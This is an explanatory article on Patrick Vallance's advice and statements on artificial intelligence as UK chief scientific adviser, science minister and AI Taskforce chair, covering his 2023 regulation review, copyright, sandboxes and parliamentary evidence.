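# Patrick Vallance on Artificial Intelligence: Chief Scientific Adviser, Science Minister and AI Taskforce Chair

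## What a chief scientific adviser does, and the posts Vallance has held

Patrick Vallance, Lord Vallance of Balham, is a British physician who ran research at a drug company before going to work for the UK government. He was Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) from April 2018 to April 2023, and the public came to know him through the televised Covid-19 briefings. He served as science minister in Keir Starmer's Labour government from July 2024 to July 2026. Since then he has chaired the AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government that directs the UK's AI strategy. He has made statements about AI in all three roles and as a private citizen between jobs, and how much a statement reveals about his own views depends on the capacity in which he made it.

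### Advising and deciding

The GCSA advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on science and heads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which publishes scientific advice and studies of future developments for government. The post has existed since 1964. In June 2018, a little over two months into the job, Vallance described the role to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2018). He said the adviser must give ministers the current scientific evidence, including its gaps, and be "fearless" about it because the advice will not always be popular.

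Number 10, ministers and permanent secretaries (the officials who run departments) can ask GO-Science for work, as Vallance explained in *Over 10,000 problem solvers at your disposal* (2019), an article for fellow civil servants. The office can also choose its own subjects, as it did with blockchain. Departments have their own chief scientific advisers, whom Vallance met every week. He chaired SAGE, the group of scientists that advises government in emergencies, and co-chaired the Council for Science and Technology, the Prime Minister's independent advisory body. The job involves a lot of convening but carries very little power, because GO-Science does not fund research and the GCSA cannot make a department do anything.

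In 2018, a peer asked Vallance what he would do if the Prime Minister wanted to know whether technology could solve the problem of the Irish border after Brexit. Vallance replied that he would probably convene an expert panel and then write a report on the state of the technology, how fast it might change, and the opportunities, risks and gaps in the evidence. The report would not recommend a course of action.

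Vallance gave a fuller account on 3 May 2023, about a month after leaving the post, at a farewell hearing before MPs. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from that day, he argues that a GCSA needs to be an expert only in applying scientific method to whatever the problem is. The other skills he describes are bringing the right people together and questioning them until the uncertainties are clear. He gave the example of COP26, the 2021 climate summit, where he acted as chief scientist without being a climate scientist, though he acknowledged that knowing how vaccines are made helped in the pandemic. AI is closer to the COP26 case. Vallance's expertise is in medicine and drug development, so his formal advice on AI rests largely on other people's knowledge.

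The MPs' committee had criticised SAGE for having too few economists. Vallance told them they were "completely wrong". He argued that a single board weighing the science and the economics together would make trade-offs that, in a democracy, ministers should make. He left open whether economists should have a separate channel. Later in the hearing, an MP asked whether he had pressed the government for a competitive visa system for scientists. He said he had, but when asked about the response, he said that he had fed in his advice and it was for ministers to decide; he supposed that the feedback was the action. While still in post, he had put the same idea more bluntly in a speech, saying that scientists who work with policymakers should "stay in their tramlines", as Research Professional News reported in *Chief scientific adviser says science advice often gets "muddled up"*.

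In practice, the GCSA has also recommended courses of action, as in the reviews of the regulation of several technologies that the government commissioned in 2023. Vallance's successor, the mathematical biologist Angela McLean, told MPs in July 2023 that ministers had so far accepted every recommendation. These reviews went some way beyond the 2018 border report, which would have only described the options. Ministers still made the decisions, but the proposals were the adviser's, so the reviews are better evidence of the adviser's judgement than a neutral survey of a technology would be.

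Two of Vallance's other views about the post affect what survives of his advice. He thought science advice to government should be public, and he told the MPs that all the reports from his time had been published, though for some of them "we had to battle a bit". During the pandemic he had SAGE's minutes and papers published while the emergency was still going on, whereas the earlier practice was to wait until it ended. He also thought a GCSA should leave after five years, because the appointment is meant to bring in somebody with an outside perspective.

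### From GlaxoSmithKline to the AI Taskforce

The government's biography, *Lord Vallance*, describes a career in medicine and then in industry. Vallance was a hospital consultant and led the Division of Medicine at University College London, where his research included work on large databases of electronic health records. In 2006 he joined the drug company GlaxoSmithKline as head of drug discovery, and from 2012 to 2017 he was its president of research and development. In office, he brought up his time in industry more readily than any other part of his background. He told the Lords that he had spent 12 years in private-sector science and wanted government to listen to the private sector as well as to universities. His years at GlaxoSmithKline also gave him long experience of a heavily regulated industry from the companies' side.

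He became GCSA on 4 April 2018. In June 2021 the government also made him National Technology Adviser and head of a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office (Academy of Medical Sciences, *Prime Minister's plans to make the UK a global science superpower*, 2021). At the same time it created a National Science and Technology Council, chaired by the Prime Minister. So for his last two years Vallance also helped shape national technology strategy, a more active role than supplying evidence on request.

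He left in April 2023 and returned on 5 July 2024 as a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the department responsible for science and AI, with a seat in the House of Lords. From September 2025 he was also a minister in the energy department, and his title, which never included AI, expanded to Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear.

UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham* gives 20 July 2026 as the end of both his ministerial posts, while the government's biography gives 22 July. The earlier date is the better one, because Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026) reported his resignation, "for personal reasons", on the afternoon of 20 July. The biography's date may reflect the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), published on 22 July, which announced that DSIT's functions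 would be shared out among other departments.

He soon returned to government. On 24 July the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made him chair of the AI Taskforce, announcing the appointment in a press release titled *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is his first government post devoted entirely to AI.

### The aims of 2018

Vallance told the MPs in May 2023 that he had come into government with three aims: the science system inside government, climate, and innovation. AI was not among them. He had planned to do slightly less on biomedicine, which he said "did not exactly work out".

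The list he gave the Lords in June 2018 was longer but also did not include AI. He wanted a stronger network of departmental advisers, better careers for government scientists, and departments that knew how to ask for scientific advice. Outside government, he wanted closer links with scientists, more private research spending, and a public that took part in science and made demands of it. When a peer asked whether he covered technology as well as science, he gave blockchain, gene editing, autonomous vehicles, robotics and quantum computing as examples.

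McLean took over on 1 April 2023. That July, in another session of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), she listed her own five priorities as resilience, the government's science and technology framework, a more scientific civil service, AI, and climate change. She had attended Cabinet for an early discussion of AI very soon after she arrived.

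The lists were written five years apart, and in that time large language models went from a research topic to a product that anyone could use, so the difference between the lists is weak evidence about the two people. By May 2023 Vallance too was telling MPs that AI would be "an enormous issue". His substantial statements on AI begin with a review of digital regulation that he delivered in the last weeks of his five-year term, so anyone who wants to know what he thinks has no long run of earlier advice to compare them with.

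### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

In spring 2020 Vallance set up the Vaccine Taskforce to obtain vaccines against Covid-19. By his account it started in March, while the government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* dates it to early April. It sat in the business department and was meant to bring government, universities and industry into one effort. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialises in biotechnology, took over in May 2020. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the original team was a small group of civil servants with little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry.

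(The July 2026 press release describes Vallance as best known for his "leadership" of this taskforce. That is too generous. An earlier government announcement, *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked decisively and at great pace*, divides the credit more accurately: Vallance established the taskforce and Bingham led it.)

Vallance gave seven reasons for the taskforce's success in *Key features of the Vaccines Task Force* (February 2021), a one-page personal note. Experts came in quickly from outside government, and because an existing department hosted them, nobody had to build an IT or personnel system first. The Treasury accepted that all the projects might fail. Officials planned vaccine purchases alongside the research, so that small companies could expect a customer. Businesses got a package of help, from early contact with regulators to shared financial risk. The goal was clear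 and measurable. A single person was accountable to the Prime Minister for the whole programme and could make decisions quickly, with very few committees. Officials also considered long-term investment from the start.

Much of this predated the pandemic. The note refers back to the Council for Science and Technology's *Principles for running a successful mission* (2018), advice that the council and Vallance had written for the government's industrial strategy. A "mission" here means an ambitious programme with a measurable outcome and no solution fixed in advance. The paper calls for ring-fenced money, one accountable leader with no other job, and a full-time team of about eight to ten people from the departments involved, with outside experts where needed. The team should be free to take risks between a small number of decision points, and it should get credit for reaching a quick "no-go"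 as well as for succeeding. Where existing rules stand in the way, it should be able to set up a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited live test of new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. The Vaccine Taskforce differed from this plan in at least one important way, because its head answered to the Prime Minister rather than to the ministers of a lead department.

Graham Stringer, one of the MPs at the May 2023 hearing, doubted that a government could work this way outside an emergency. He took Bingham's criticism of the civil service to be that people break rules and take big risks in an emergency, but the system cannot keep doing so in ordinary work. Vallance agreed that this happens everywhere. After every crisis in industry, he said, people talked about how to "bottle" the way they had just behaved. But he pointed out that the principles came from a paper written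 before the pandemic, and he concluded that the model "does not require an emergency". It does require a change of approach, because the work cuts across departmental boundaries.

The reply is only half convincing, because it shows that the idea did not depend on an emergency but does not show the same of the results. Vallance gave the MPs no peacetime example of the model working, and an emergency is a very good reason for a finance ministry to accept that all its money might be lost.

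Governments have copied the Vaccine Taskforce model for AI. In June 2023 the Conservative government announced a chair for its Foundation Model Taskforce, a body for research on the safety of large general-purpose AI models. The press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, cited the Vaccine Taskforce as the model, and Burnham's government cited it again in July 2026. The measurable goal on Vallance's list is difficult to apply to the new AI Taskforce, because "growth" and better public services are much harder to measure than whether a vaccine wins approval. Vallance conceded in his own note that some of the seven features were specific to the task in hand.

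### Three kinds of record

Vallance's statements on AI come as signed advice, as evidence he gave out of office, and as statements on behalf of a government.

Vallance's signed advice was commissioned, so somebody else chose the question. The main example is the March 2023 review of digital regulation, which he wrote for the Chancellor. If a subject is missing from such a document, that is weak evidence that he thought it unimportant. The advice is also not meant to express his personal views. Wonkhe's *The unofficial reintroduction to Patrick Vallance* cites an interview with the Institute for Government, a think tank, in which he described the role as giving advice based on evidence rather than his opinion as a scientist. Signed advice does show what he was prepared to put his name to after consultation and with time to choose the words.

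Vallance spoke most freely at the hearing of 3 May 2023, when he had left government and not yet returned. He reminded the MPs more than once that he was no longer part of it, and he marked some of his answers on AI as his own view. But MPs put most of the AI questions in what one of them called a "quick-fire" round, and he answered in a few sentences, without notes or references. His remarks that morning are therefore good evidence of which way he leaned, though not of a worked-out position.

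Ministers speak under collective responsibility, the convention that they publicly support agreed government policy whatever their private view. It applied to Vallance from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026. A statement from those two years shows what the government's policy was and that he was willing to defend it, but not whether he privately agreed. His silence on a policy doesn't show that he agreed either, since a minister who disagrees is supposed to keep quiet or resign. As chair of the AI Taskforce he no longer holds a ministerial post, but he reports directly to the Prime Minister and his first comments in the job appeared in a government press release, so in practice he is probably not much freer to disagree publicly.

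Some documents that look like Vallance's date from the tenure of his successor, McLean. The reviews of regulation in the life sciences and the creative industries continue the series he began, but McLean told MPs that her office had delivered both since she arrived. GO-Science's paper on the future risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is the most likely to be mistaken for his, because it deals directly with AI risk and comes from the office he ran for five years. GO-Science published it in October 2023, six months after McLean took over, so it is not evidence of what Vallance thinks.

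## Written advice: the March 2023 review of digital regulation

Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced a programme of advice on how the UK should regulate emerging technologies in his November 2022 Autumn Statement. Vallance led the programme, and its first report, on digital technologies, came out in March 2023. The government accepted all of the report's recommendations that month. More than three years later, the government had still not built the regulatory sandbox Vallance had recommended and had moved away from his advice on copyright.

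### The commission and the diagnosis

In a letter to Hunt dated 17 February, *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) described the task as finding "opportunities and enablers for pro-innovation regulation" in sectors that could attract investment and grow. The UK Government's *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) names two entrepreneurs who supported him on the digital report, Matt Clifford and Priya Lakhani. Clifford had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, and later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government. Lakhani had founded Century Tech, which sells AI teaching software. Their job was to work with industry to find out what was keeping new technology off the market.

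The team also spoke to departments, regulators and academics. The 13-page report, *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), covers drones, satellites and cyber security as well as AI. None of its ten footnotes are in the pages on AI, so readers cannot check what Vallance says AI companies need or find out which companies told him so.

Vallance proposed three stages for regulating a new technology. While the technology is young, the UK should keep its rules flexible and be willing to diverge from other countries, in the hope of setting the standards for markets it wants to lead. As companies try to grow, regulators should run experiments such as sandboxes and learn from them. Once the technology is established, the UK should seek to harmonise its rules with those of other countries so that British companies can sell abroad. Vallance did not say which stage AI had reached.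 It is hard to assign AI to one stage, because millions of people may be using a model while its makers are still finding out what it can do.

He found four problems with the existing system:

- **Fragmentation.** More than ten regulators deal directly with digital technologies, and their mandates overlap and sometimes contradict each other. Small companies may not know which one to approach.
- **Pacing.** Technology often changes faster than regulators can respond.
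- **Skills.** Regulators lose AI and data experts to private companies that pay more.
- **Incentives.** A regulator gains little by approving something new, so it tends to reduce risk further when it could be supporting innovation.

The February letter had a fifth, capacity. Regulators said they could not sustain the staff and money that sandboxes and similar schemes need. In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023, Vallance's successor, McLean, agreed with a peer's summary that regulators might need more money and skills. She wanted people to move between regulators and the companies they regulate. The committee's chair pointed out that this could leave regulators too close to those companies, and McLean did not deny it.

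Vallance attributed to industry two claims in the review that are easily mistaken for his own. One is that the UK had a "12-to-24-month window" to become a top place to build foundational AI companies. The other is that regulating emerging digital technologies too early is a greater risk than regulating too late. Vallance had reported a clear message from industry that the government should avoid regulating too early, but in its response the UK government presented this as part of his ninth recommendation. That recommendation was for government and regulators to keep talking to industry about safety, risk and benefits, and to quickly build enough expertise to shape the rules "at the right time".

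Still, Vallance did more than report industry's views. In the review he himself concluded that the government must act urgently, and in the February letter he wrote, without attributing the point to industry, that restrictive rules introduced too early can hinder a new technology. This is a weaker claim than industry's, because he did not compare the danger of regulating too early with that of regulating too late. In the same passage he warned that slow regulators delay products and undermine trust. The safest reading is that Vallance thought early regulation could do harm, and that he reported but did not contradict industry's view that this was the greater harm.

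### Recommendation 1: the sandbox

Vallance's first recommendation was a sandbox for AI, jointly run by several regulators and open within six months. He suggested that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) should support it. The forum brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance. Firms in the sandbox would get "a well-defined relaxation of rules" and face no risk of fines or liability.

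Vallance named AI medical devices as one of the areas to start with. A company with software that looks for tumours in chest scans, for example, would need the medicines regulator, the MHRA, to accept the software as a medical device, and the data protection regulator to accept how it handles patients' records. The MHRA is not a member of the DRCF, so the forum would first have to bring it in. The company would apply by a published deadline and get feedback even if it was rejected. If it was accepted, the company and the regulators would agree which rules to relax, how to protect patients and their privacy, and what would count as success.

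A hospital would then use the software on real patients for a limited time, under the regulators' supervision. At the end, the regulators would have to give the company a single joint decision on its licence instead of sending it to each of them in turn. They would also publish what they learned and use it to revise the rules for everybody.

The guaranteed decision is the most valuable part of this for the company. But the review does not say who would compensate a patient if the software missed a tumour and the company was free of liability. Vallance also did not say which legal power would let regulators set rules aside, though he noted that some of his proposals might need legislation.

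The government said it would start work with regulators immediately and give details alongside its AI white paper. By May 2023 the timetable was six to twelve months. An MP on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Vallance whether he was happy with that. He said regulation had to keep up with the technology and faster was better, but he accepted the government would want to do it properly. He added that some regulators had already started an "embryonic sandbox" themselves.

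The DRCF announced its AI and Digital Hub in September 2023 and launched it on 22 April 2024, as the law firm RPC reported in *UK’s Digital Regulation Co-operation Forum announces new AI and Digital Hub Pilot*. The launch came 13 months after the review. The Hub gave companies free, informal advice on questions that fell within the remits of at least two of the DRCF's four regulators, but did not relax any rules.

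The idea for the Hub did not start with Vallance either. The DRCF's *New report* (2023) traces it to research by the consultancy EY Seren, which the regulators paid for from a government fund launched in November 2022. Vallance knew about this work, because his review mentions the forum's pilot of an advice service and lists such services among possible complements to a sandbox. He got an advice service of this kind rather than a sandbox.

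In its pilot year the Hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and gave some help to another 11, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). It aimed to answer within eight weeks, but the full answers took between 93 and 169 days, partly because every regulator involved had to sign off each one. The total cost was about £1.27 million, or roughly £63,000 for each company helped. Companies told the outside evaluators that they understood the rules better, and one made the UK a priority market as a result. Even the longer estimate of industry's window had passed by October 2025, when the regulators said they were launching a new support hub. The new hub, reported in Hersey's *UK plans improved hub for AI regulation advice following pilot* (2025), would start with questions about agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of many steps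 by themselves).

The Labour government revived the stronger version as the AI Growth Lab, in which companies would sell AI products in live markets under close supervision. It asked for evidence between October 2025 and January 2026, and the Chancellor then announced plans to legislate, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Ministers said in the UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), July guidance for businesses, that they would seek powers to suspend or modify legislation for a limited time, and to make the change permanent if the test went well. The plan is close to what Vallance described, and medical technology is again among the examples, but the review did not go as far as permanent changes.

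The version that has opened is advisory. The government launched it for legal services in June 2026, with three legal regulators and the data protection regulator taking part, and said that legal requirements "will remain the same". Applications opened in August. The notice for applicants, *AI Growth Lab*, rules out any approval, safe harbour or letter of comfort, so a company gets none of the protection from fines or liability that Vallance's definition included.

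In September 2026 a new Chancellor, John Healey, was still promising powers to help businesses test technologies, including medical treatments (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)). The maker of the tumour software would probably do better with the MHRA alone, which has been testing AI medical devices in its own "AI Airlock" since 2024. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced another airlock for digital mental health products.

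Some peers worry about which rules a real sandbox might suspend. In March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that no sandbox could modify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the government would build safeguards into the lab (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

### Recommendation 2: copyright

To train generative AI, developers copy enormous numbers of books, pictures and recordings, many of them under copyright. Since 2014, UK law has allowed text and data mining without the copyright owner's permission only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK therefore needs a licence or some other defence.

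In the headline of his second recommendation, Vallance asked only for "a clear policy position" on intellectual property and generative AI. In the text below it, he wrote that if the government wanted an innovative AI industry, it should let developers mine publicly available material for any purpose, including copyrighted material, and enforce owners' rights against what the models produce. Under this approach, a novelist could not stop a company from training a model on a novel, but could sue if the model reproduced passages from it.

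He also proposed protections for copyright owners: a code of practice, labels on images that AI had generated or altered, clearer guidance on companies' legal duties, and tools to detect infringement. He recognised that generative AI was a challenge to the creative industries as well as an opportunity, but thought that restricting training data would probably put the UK at a disadvantage. His advice was conditional on an aim that the government already had, and he did not weigh that aim against artists' incomes, so the advice is limited evidence of his own view.

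The UK government accepted the recommendation but changed its substance. Vallance's proposal would have removed the need for rights holders' permission. The government instead promised a code of practice by the summer of 2023, and said that a company that signed up could expect rights holders to offer it "a reasonable licence", which is permission that usually has to be paid for.

When an MP asked Vallance in May 2023 whether the creative industries would agree to a code, he did not predict an outcome. He told the Commons committee that people are inevitably influenced by the pictures they see and the music they hear when they make their own, without necessarily copying them. The difficulty with AI, he said, was deciding what counts as the equivalent of human influence and what counts as copying. He thought tracking which data had gone into a model would eventually help, though the technology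 to do so did not yet exist. For now, he thought over-regulating inputs "would probably just stifle innovation".

The comparison explains why Vallance wanted to enforce rights against outputs, since the law treats a human painter that way. It fits training less well. A painter who visits a gallery makes no copies of the pictures, but a developer usually copies the works used for training, and copyright restricts copying. A painter also cannot study every picture ever put online and then fill thousands of orders a day. Vallance used the comparison to pose the problem and did not tell the MPs where the line should fall.

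The code never appeared; in February 2024 the government announced that the working group of AI companies and rights holders could not agree on one. The Labour government consulted again from December 2024 and preferred to let developers train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out. This offered owners more than Vallance's review, which contained no opt-out.

In January 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, defended the government's approach in the Lords. He gave three principles: control for rights holders, access to data for developers, and transparency about what developers use. Access had been the core of his 2023 advice, and transparency fits his remark to the MPs about tracking inputs. Control for rights holders was new, and it is difficult to reconcile with allowing mining for any purpose. But he was speaking for the government, so the change may not reflect his own view.

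Creators objected to both versions. They want developers to ask permission before using their work and to pay for it, and they argue that enforcement against outputs does little to help creators who cannot find out whether a developer used their work. In *Protect creators' rights*, an April 2026 parliamentary petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asks for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate licences. In July 2026 publishers pressed ministers to make AI companies license content, after the American company Anthropic agreed a record $1.5 billion settlement (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*).

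*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, makes the case for liberal rules on training data. Biga argues that creators keep their rights over outputs even under such rules, and that the training stage may not be the best place to protect them. He says countries with strict rules give up the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. He acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He calls the European Union's opt-out the balanced approach, provided that owners can register their objection in a standard machine-readable form. That approach is less permissive than the one Vallance asked for in 2023.

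The argument about outputs also leaves a gap that neither Biga nor Vallance closes, because copyright protects particular works and not styles. A model trained on an illustrator's whole career can produce new pictures in the same style, which may draw away the illustrator's customers without infringing copyright at the output stage. For many creators that is the main harm, and only a rule about inputs would address it.

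The creators won the political argument, or at least stopped the change. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among those who fought the exemption (IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026)). On 18 March 2026 the government said an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, and published a report that found the government needed to do more work before settling on a long-term approach. Eight days later a minister told the Lords that the government had not yet found a solution to all the concerns. In August, replying to Phelan's petition, the government said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work and support both industries. It was reviewing how creators can control their works online, including what developers should disclose about their training data.

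The law has not changed since Vallance called it unclear, and the courts have not settled it. Getty Images lost its copyright claim against the AI company Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). During the trial, Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself, so the appeal cannot decide whether training in the UK on protected works is lawful. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask who in government was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). She also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness) that the government had planned for the summer.

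### Recommendation 3: public data

Vallance also wanted companies to have easier access to public sector data and departments to share more data with one another. He proposed a competition in which companies would offer ideas for improving public services and the government would quickly supply the data they needed, with technical protections for privacy and continuing public involvement. The government replied that it had already promised a Data Marketplace, a catalogue of public sector data for officials, by 2025, and that it would explore opening it to companies.

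In a smaller recommendation, Vallance asked the data protection regulator to make clear when companies that sell AI as an online service may reuse customers' personal information to improve their models. The government agreed in principle and left the decision to the regulator.

### Severe and long-term risk

Vallance mentions AI risk several times in the review, always in general terms. He says government should minimise the risks of digital technologies "both now and in the future". He says regulators are right to guard against the risks of AI, but should also consider what society loses when innovation doesn't happen. He adds that acceptable risk depends on the sector. He does not discuss models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, people who use AI to build weapons, or any test that a developer should run before releasing a powerful model. He seems to have in mind only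 risks that a regulator would meet in a particular product.

The commission explains much of this. Hunt had asked how regulation could help companies grow, Vallance had about four months, and his team gathered evidence largely from industry and regulators. The date also matters, because the review came out a week before the open letter that made a pause in AI development a public issue. There is also direct evidence that Vallance was thinking about the subject. Less than two months after the review, MPs asked him an open question about what they should examine in AI, and he raised unexpected behaviour by large models.

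But the commission does not fully excuse this omission. In the February letter Vallance had defined pro-innovation regulation as a way to speed up new technology safely and "within a sound ethical framework", so safety was within his terms. He did discuss a security threat elsewhere in the review, citing the 39% of businesses that had reported a cyber breach or attack in a year to support legal protection for security researchers. The last section, on newly emerging technologies, was a natural place to mention what more capable AI might do, but he used it to pass on industry's warning about regulating too early. He probably regarded severe risk as a question for another document, though he did not write one while he was GCSA.

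### Other advice from the GCSA years

The government also published the Science and Technology Framework in March 2023. McLean told the House of Lords committee that Vallance wrote it. In about 30 pages, it sets out ten things a country must do to turn scientific advances into prosperity and security, including investing in research, developing skills, financing small science companies, and using government purchasing to encourage innovation. It names AI as one of five critical technologies, with quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and future telecommunications. The ten points apply to all five, and McLean said it would be "super-interesting" to work out what they meant for large language models, which suggests that nobody had yet done so.

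GO-Science's 2021 report on large-scale computing has even less to do with AI policy. It argues for better coordination of the UK's most powerful computers, which AI researchers share with climate scientists, engineers and many others.

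## Spoken evidence in 2023: jobs, truth, unexpected behaviour and what to regulate

Eleven of the 76 questions in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript of 3 May 2023 are about AI. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, began by asking whether the speed of AI's progress over five years had surprised Vallance. He said it had surprised everyone, and that large generative models, built with huge amounts of data and computing power, were doing things that even people close to the field had not been sure they would do.

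Another Conservative, Tracey Crouch, mentioned the "end of days" reporting about AI and asked Vallance what he would say to reassure a worried public. He started with the benefits and said people "shouldn't view this as all risk". AI was already improving medical imaging, and he expected it to make everyday work easier in law and many other fields.

Medicine is the field Vallance knows best, and the only one where he described how a benefit of AI might reach people. If AI takes over part of a doctor's work, patients could get more time with the doctor. Vallance said only that this "could be a good outcome". Whether it happens depends on how the hospital uses the hours it saves, since one with a long waiting list might book more appointments instead.

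### Three concerns

Fletcher also asked what the committee should look into. Vallance suggested finding out whether AI was heading towards "one massive model", as some people in the field believed, and what would follow if it was not. He then named three concerns for society: how to tell what is true, the effect on jobs, and models that do things nobody expected.

He told Crouch that truth was the most immediate of these, because AI can imitate so many kinds of material. He suggested marking AI output as such, where appropriate, so that people would not "inadvertently" take it for something else. Labels help prevent such accidental mistakes, but somebody who wants to deceive people will remove the label or use a model that does not add one. A label also shows only where a picture or text came from, not whether it is accurate.

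Vallance said less about unexpected behaviour. He called it possibly "a slightly longer-term question", said people disagreed about how far it could go, and advised the MPs to find out what assumptions lay behind the disagreement. This was sensible advice, but it does not show which side he found more convincing. He offered no remedy for unexpected behaviour, and he did not return to it when Crouch asked about the alarming press coverage, although it was the concern closest to what she had described. He answered her on truth and jobs, and offered a remedy for each.

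He raised the subject again that July, at a Tony Blair Institute conference. The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) paraphrases him as describing an "autonomous" threat that concerned all countries, and quotes him as saying, "We really don't know where that is going to go". He seems to have taken the risk seriously while being unsure how large it was. The quotation is too short to show whether he had become more worried since May.

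### The Industrial Revolution comparison

Vallance told the MPs that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. He later explained that economic output fell at first during that period, as people moved into different work, and the benefit came afterwards. If AI follows the same course, the people who lose their jobs early may not be the ones who benefit later.

He therefore wanted the government to "get ahead of that" by working out which jobs and sectors AI would affect most. It could then plan to retrain people, or to give them time back to do their existing jobs differently. He thought that where AI can do the work, many people could end up either with no job or with a job that only humans can do, but he did not say which was more likely.

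Vallance's advice to plan early is stronger than the history he used to support it. Most economic historians find that British output grew slowly in the early decades of industrialisation, but did not fall. Robert Allen, an economic historian, has pointed out that output per worker rose by nearly half between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about an eighth. This is a better argument for early planning than Vallance's own, because it means that national output can grow for decades while many workers gain very little, and a government that waited for output to fall might act too late.

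The Independent used the comparison in its headline, *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution*. The article opens with jobs, then mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had just left Google and warned about the dangers of chatbots. It is accurate and quotes Vallance at length, including his view that truth was the most immediate problem. But a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would think he had come to Parliament mainly to warn about jobs, when he had listed jobs second and described the benefits as the starting point. The article also leaves out his remark that people disagree about how far unexpected behaviour could go, which makes him sound a little more certain of the risk than he was.

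By July he was using the comparison more freely. According to The National, he told the conference, "This is the Industrial Revolution all over again", with jobs changing beyond recognition. The published quotations don't include a sequence of job losses and gains, so the May version is the one to rely on.

### International agreement, a pause and China

Fletcher asked whether AI needed its own version of the UN climate conferences, so that one country's actions did not harm another. Vallance agreed that the issue was global. He said no country could protect itself alone against a harmful effect of AI, so there had to be an international position on how to think about it. He did not say what that position should be or who should enforce it.

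Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, then asked whether the people calling for a pause in AI development were wrong, given that China and others would carry on. Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible, and Stringer agreed.

Vallance rejected only a pause by one country acting alone, which the open letter of March 2023 had not proposed. The letter had asked all AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Vallance did not say what he would think of a pause that the United States and China both joined. His answer to Fletcher leaves room for one, because he had just argued that countries could not deal with AI's harms separately.

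Any such agreement would need to include China, and in July Vallance called on the UK government to invite the country to the AI summit planned for that autumn. He said it was "never sensible" to exclude countries that were leading in a field. He added that China was doing very important work on AI and raising some legitimate questions about how to respond to it.

Others had made the case before him. In June the government had said only that "like-minded" countries would be invited, and senior Conservative MPs had urged the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, to include China, The Independent reported. In September the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, announced that Britain had invited China, which he noted was one of the leading nations in AI (James and Young, for Reuters). Some Conservatives, including a former prime minister, wanted Sunak to withdraw the invitation, but he refused, The Independent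 reported in October. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) gave another reason for inviting China, which was that it already had detailed rules for emerging technology.

China came to the summit at Bletchley Park in November and signed its declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended the invitation to MPs in much the same terms as Vallance had used. She said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) that there could be no substantive conversation about AI without the leading AI nations. The government had done what Vallance wanted, though there is no sign that it did so because he asked. The declaration committed its signatories only to general aims, and China did not join the separate agreement on testing new models before release.

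### A national ability to test models

In May Vallance had told the MPs that the UK should be able to test other people's models but should not try to build a rival. New models would come from big companies, he said, and the country needed the "core national capability" to probe and understand them. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether he was worried that the UK's technology sector would depend on large foreign companies. Vallance mentioned DeepMind, a leading AI company based in London, but acknowledged that it was American-owned. He doubted that a state-made language model would be a good use of public money, and compared it to past attempts to invent a new internet.

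He presented this as an opinion, saying "But I may be wrong". When Clark mentioned what other witnesses had recommended, he replied that they might be right. He was firmer about the purpose of testing, which was to find the models' vulnerabilities and learn how to use and improve them.

The government set up something close to this. The Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. It tests frontier AI for the government. Vallance deserves limited credit for the idea, because ministers had announced funding for the taskforce in late April, before the hearing.

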